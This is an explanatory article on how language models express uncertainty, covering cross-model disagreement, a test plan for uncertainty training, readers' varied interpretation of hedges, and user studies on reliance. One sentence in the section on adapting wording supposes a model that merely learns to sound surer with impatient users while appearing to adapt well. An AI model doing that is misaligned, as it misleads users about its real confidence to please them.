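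Suppose a model answers 30 to the triangle problem every time, while models from two other companies answer 24. If similarity is 1 for the same answer and 0 for a different one, the model's inconsistency is 0 but its disagreement with the other models is 1, so the total gives a warning. If all three models misread the figure the same way, both numbers are 0 and there is no warning.

In tests with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, the combined measure identified unreliable answers better than inconsistency alone, and often needed fewer queries. According to MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, the researchers got the best results by simply choosing models from different companies. Disagreement works best when a question has one correct answer and is less useful for open-ended tasks, probably because two good responses can differ.

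It is usually better to compare models when the user asks the question and report this disagreement separately, as in "This model consistently gets 30, but two others get 24." Putting the disagreement into the training labels would teach the model to write "The area is possibly 30," which is better calibrated but unfaithful, since the model always answers 30. The model would also have to learn from examples which questions it tends to get wrong, and in Yax and colleagues' experiment such knowledge barely transferred to unfamiliar subjects.

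### A test plan

A developer who has trained a model to describe its uncertainty can find out what it learned with six tests.

1. **New topics.** Leave whole topics out of the training data, and score the descriptions the model writes, not a probe. If faithfulness falls sharply on those topics, the model has learned about particular subjects.
2. **Accuracy or consistency.** On the new topics, compare stated confidence with both. Report questions where every sample gives the same wrong answer separately, because an average hides them.
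3. **Another model.** Train a second model on the same data about the first. If it predicts the first model's consistency equally well, the training has probably taught a general sense of difficulty. The comparison should focus on questions where the two models behave differently. If they agree on 80% of 1,000 questions, only 200 remain, and an AUROC on 200 questions has a standard error of about 0.04. With 5,000 questions it is about 0.02.
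4. **Text alone.** Fit a simple predictor to visible features such as the length of the answer. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a predictor with ten such features matched or beat probes of the model's activations when models wrote their own answers.
5. **A changed model.** Fine-tune the model on new answers without any descriptions, then measure its behaviour again. Self-knowledge should follow the new behaviour, while a memorised rule will keep describing the old one.
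6. **Real alternatives.** If the model writes summaries, sample fresh answers to new questions and count how many of the alternatives it names actually appear.

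## Whether readers understand the descriptions

A model can pass all six of these tests and still mislead its readers. Suppose it dates the bridge to 1912 in 70% of samples and writes "It was probably 1912." That sentence is faithful for a reader who takes "probably" to mean about 70%, but another reader may take it to mean 55% or 90%. Faithfulness scores don't capture this difference because they assign the wording a single decisiveness value for all readers.

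### From words to probabilities

Psychologists have studied such phrases for over half a century, mostly by asking people to assign a number to each one. Mosteller and Youtz combined 20 of these studies into a benchmark, which *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) uses to test language models. Different groups of people gave similar averages for most words. The main exception was "possible", which some people placed near 0% and others near 50%, for an average of about 37%. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites a range of 17% to 89% for the same word.

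Similar group averages can hide large differences between individuals. *Variability in the interpretation of Dutch probability phrases* (2019) found that people from the same population interpreted the phrases very differently, and that statisticians varied about as much as everyone else. People largely agreed on extreme words such as "always" and "impossible" but not on the words in between.

In research that Ulmer and colleagues review, people also read a phrase as a higher probability when the event it described was common or had severe consequences. They took "possible" to mean a higher chance for deafness than for insomnia, even when the two were equally prevalent, perhaps because they expect speakers to soften bad news. The same hedge may therefore convey different confidence in a medical answer than in a trivia answer.

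In the Mosteller and Youtz benchmark, the average probabilities for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85% rather than 100%, so a developer making a table of words and their probabilities can't fill in the bottom half by subtracting the top half's values from 100%.

### What this does to a fixed table

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning uses a fixed table that maps confidence levels to hedging phrases. Such a table can match readers' average interpretation of a phrase without matching any individual reader's. Suppose a quarter of readers take "possible" to mean 5% and the rest take it to mean 50%. The average is 39%, so a model with an intrinsic confidence of 0.39 gets a perfect faithfulness score for writing "possible". If the two groups are scored separately, the same sentence gets 0.66 for the first and 0.89 for the second. A table with four or five widely spaced phrases would convey confidence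 in less detail than one with nine, but readers would confuse neighbouring levels less often.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* collected 50,000 ratings of hedged language but kept only 12,762. Four leading models wrote hedged answers to 200 factual questions at five levels of confidence, and five people rated each of 10,000 expressions from 0 to 100. The researchers calculated the average and standard deviation for each level from raters who had followed the instructions carefully, then discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from its level's average. This left 1,622 expressions with the required three or more ratings.

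If all the raters had resembled the careful ones and their ratings had followed a bell curve, about 68% would have passed the filter instead of 26%. Some raters were clearly careless, since they gave refusals a score of 100. Others may have interpreted the words differently, and the filter removes them too.

The researchers also trained a small model to convert a hedged sentence into a number. Its typical error was about 7 points, compared with 17 for GPT-5 using the 2024 decisiveness prompt, and it costs almost nothing to run. But the test compares its output with averages that leave out dissenting ratings, so it predicts a typical reader's interpretation better than any particular reader's. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fits a distribution to each phrase, which can represent disagreement among readers. Its ratings come from models guided by human ratings, so real readers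 may disagree more than its distributions suggest.

Judge models add errors of their own. Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to assign probabilities to 11 expressions. The models ranked the expressions as people do, but they put "possible" at about 51% on average, 14 points above the human figure. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belém, Kelly and colleagues (2024) found that seven of ten models read hedges much as people do, but that the truth of a statement influenced the models' readings far more than people's. A judge with this bias would rate "It was probably 1912" as more decisive if it judged the date correct, so the faithfulness score would depend partly on whether the statement was true, which it is not meant to measure.

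### Whether a model uses its own hedges consistently

Readers could learn what a model means by "probably", as they do with a colleague who always sounds doubtful, but only if the model uses the word for about the same confidence every time. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 datasets.

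They defined a marker's internal confidence as the model's average intrinsic confidence in the sentences that contain it. If a model writes "probably" in four sentences with intrinsic confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the marker's internal confidence is 0.75. They computed this value for each dataset, using only markers that appeared at least ten times, and counted the absence of a hedge as a marker. They then used each value to predict the model's confidence in new sentences with the same marker, from the same dataset or a different one.

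| Model | Average error, same dataset | Average error, other datasets | Rank correlation between datasets | The same, hedges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Even a perfectly stable marker would produce some error because individual sentences differ from the average, so the increase in error from the second column to the third is the better sign of instability. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26. A reader who had learned how the model uses markers on trivia would misjudge the model on other tasks.

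The rank correlations measure whether the markers keep their order between datasets. They are high only when sentences without hedges are included. For most of the models in the table, it is mainly the difference between hedging and not hedging that stays stable, while the order of the hedges changes a good deal.

The hedges also had similar average confidences, so the choice of hedge conveyed little. MetaFaith prompts brought these averages closer together. For Llama 3.1 8B, their spread relative to the mean fell from 0.29 to 0.13. This adds to the suspicion that such prompts mostly make models hedge more.

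Liu and Cohan tested general-purpose models, so their results don't show how a model would behave after training on a fixed table. Such training should make hedges more consistent on familiar questions, but someone would have to repeat the test on a model trained this way to find out whether the consistency carries over to other tasks.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, accept that models use hedges in their own way. For each model, they fit a separate table that gives each hedge the value that best predicts whether the model's answers are correct. Software can use such a table to flag doubtful answers, but a person who reads "very likely" knows only the phrase's ordinary meaning.

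### Whether hedges change what readers do

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. In two of the groups, half of its answers, chosen at random, began with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw general ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

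First-person hedges lowered agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8% and raised the share of correct final answers from 63.9% to 72.8%. People without AI got 74.2% right. General hedges had smaller effects that were not statistically significant. An exploratory breakdown gives the percentage of final answers that were correct.

| | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9 | 64.7 |
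| AI that never hedged | 88.5 | 33.0 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2 | 43.6 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 89.2 | 52.0 |
| General group, answers without a hedge | 94.8 | 32.8 |
| General group, answers with a hedge | 83.1 | 48.0 |

These hedges carried no information about which answers were wrong. They helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people more cautious would have helped. In the first-person group, a hedge helped by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and hurt by 3.0 when it was right. If those effects stayed the same, random hedging would stop helping once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For general hedges, the threshold would be about 57%. With a more accurate model, hedges would therefore have to track its errors to help.

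The wording also affected what people thought caused the uncertainty. About 21% of those who read first-person wording, such as "I'm not sure", attributed it to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% of those who read general wording, such as "It is unclear". The second group more often blamed conflicting sources or a hard question. First-person wording therefore suits a faithful description better.

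Hedges that track the model's confidence can improve readers' judgement. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reanalysed existing experimental results using a rule that matched the wording of each explanation to the model's confidence. Under this rule, readers' confidence was closer to the model's accuracy and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The study measured readers' beliefs, which may not match how they would act.

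Understanding an AI's uncertainty improves people's decisions only if they can act on it. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a study in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones but didn't make better decisions overall, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

More detail about uncertainty can even discourage people from checking answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Participants saw either no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each reasoning step, or highlighting on individual words. With scores for each step, people clicked a source link for 32% of answers, down from 56%, and web searches fell from 34% to 25%. Highlighting words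 raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%.

Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences. With 48 people per group, the study could easily have missed a difference of less than about seven points. The step scores were shown with a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, and the diagram may have reduced checking more than the scores did.

### Named gaps have not had their trial

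No published experiment appears to have tested how readers respond to statements such as "I don't know how to find side AB." In the closest study, *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people evaluated an AI fact-checker's verdicts on eight claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. Everyone saw the AI's certainty as a percentage. One group also read what had made the AI more or less certain, such as two conflicting passages, and another read a justification of the verdict.

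People used wrong verdicts 32% of the time with the uncertainty explanation, 39% with the justification and 36% with neither, but the differences were not significant. The explanations did affect how much of the evidence people read. They opened all of it 55% of the time with the uncertainty explanation and 83% with the percentage alone. Some found the explanations contradictory and confusing. A description that names a single gap is shorter and gives readers one thing to check, so it might work better, but it could also make them feel they had already examined the answer.

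A proper trial would give every group the same answers, half of them wrong, and vary only the description: none, a number, a hedge, a summary or a named gap. It would record how often people accept right and wrong answers, how long they take, whether they check the answer, and whether they check the step that failed. Another group should see descriptions of gaps from other problems, because any admission of ignorance, relevant or not, may make people more careful. The wrong answers should include consistent errors.

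Such a trial needs more people than the studies above. Detecting a rise in accuracy from 65% to 70% with 80% power takes about 1,370 answers per group, or 172 people per group answering eight questions each. The trial needs even more people if some participants are generally better than others.

### Adapting the wording to the listener

Since readers differ, Ulmer and colleagues want models to adapt how they express uncertainty to the user's knowledge and tolerance for risk. A nurse and a worried patient may need the same 70% explained differently. People tend to prefer giving uncertainty in words and receiving it in numbers, but someone uncomfortable with numbers may misread a percentage.

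Faithfulness has no fixed measure when a model adapts its wording to each user. If it writes "likely" for one user and "very likely" for another, both can be faithful to the same 70% confidence, but only if the model correctly estimates how each user interprets those words. A model that had only learned to sound surer with impatient users would appear to be adapting well. Band and colleagues' reader-based reward has a similar weakness.

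Ulmer and colleagues also want models to use expressions of uncertainty consistently, and their experiment shows why. They gave six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a citizen addressing a monarch. The models' use of hedges and their calibration both changed greatly with the role.

Developers can keep the measure of uncertainty fixed by separating the number from the wording, as RLMF does, and adapting only the wording to the listener. They can test the wording by asking people like the intended listener to convert it back into a number.

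### Choosing a form for a reader who may need to check

Suppose an undetected error would waste 20 minutes of a reader's time and checking the answer takes five. Checking saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 25%, so the reader should check answers that are less than 75% likely to be right. If the model calls an answer "likely", a reader who takes that to mean 65% will check it, and one who takes it to mean 80% won't. A number avoids this problem. It should be round, because listeners treat 70% as approximate and 72% as precise, and an estimate from ten samples isn't precise enough to justify 72%. For this decision, a calibrated number is more useful than a faithful one.

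Hedges are enough when the reader only needs to distinguish a confident answer from an uncertain one. A summary also gives the reader alternatives to look for. In interviews for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants said inconsistencies influenced their reliance, and some became more confident when ChatGPT repeated an answer. A summary with only one answer could therefore make an error more convincing when the model makes it consistently.

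Naming the gap could make checking faster. If knowing that AB is the problem cuts the check from five minutes to one, checking becomes worthwhile whenever the answer is less than 95% likely to be right. But readers can't judge from the gap alone how likely an error is. The best combination to try first is probably a rounded number followed by the gap, with the means of checking close at hand. In the study by Warren and colleagues, where the evidence was in the same window, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies with links to outside sources, people clicked only 10% to 28% of the time.
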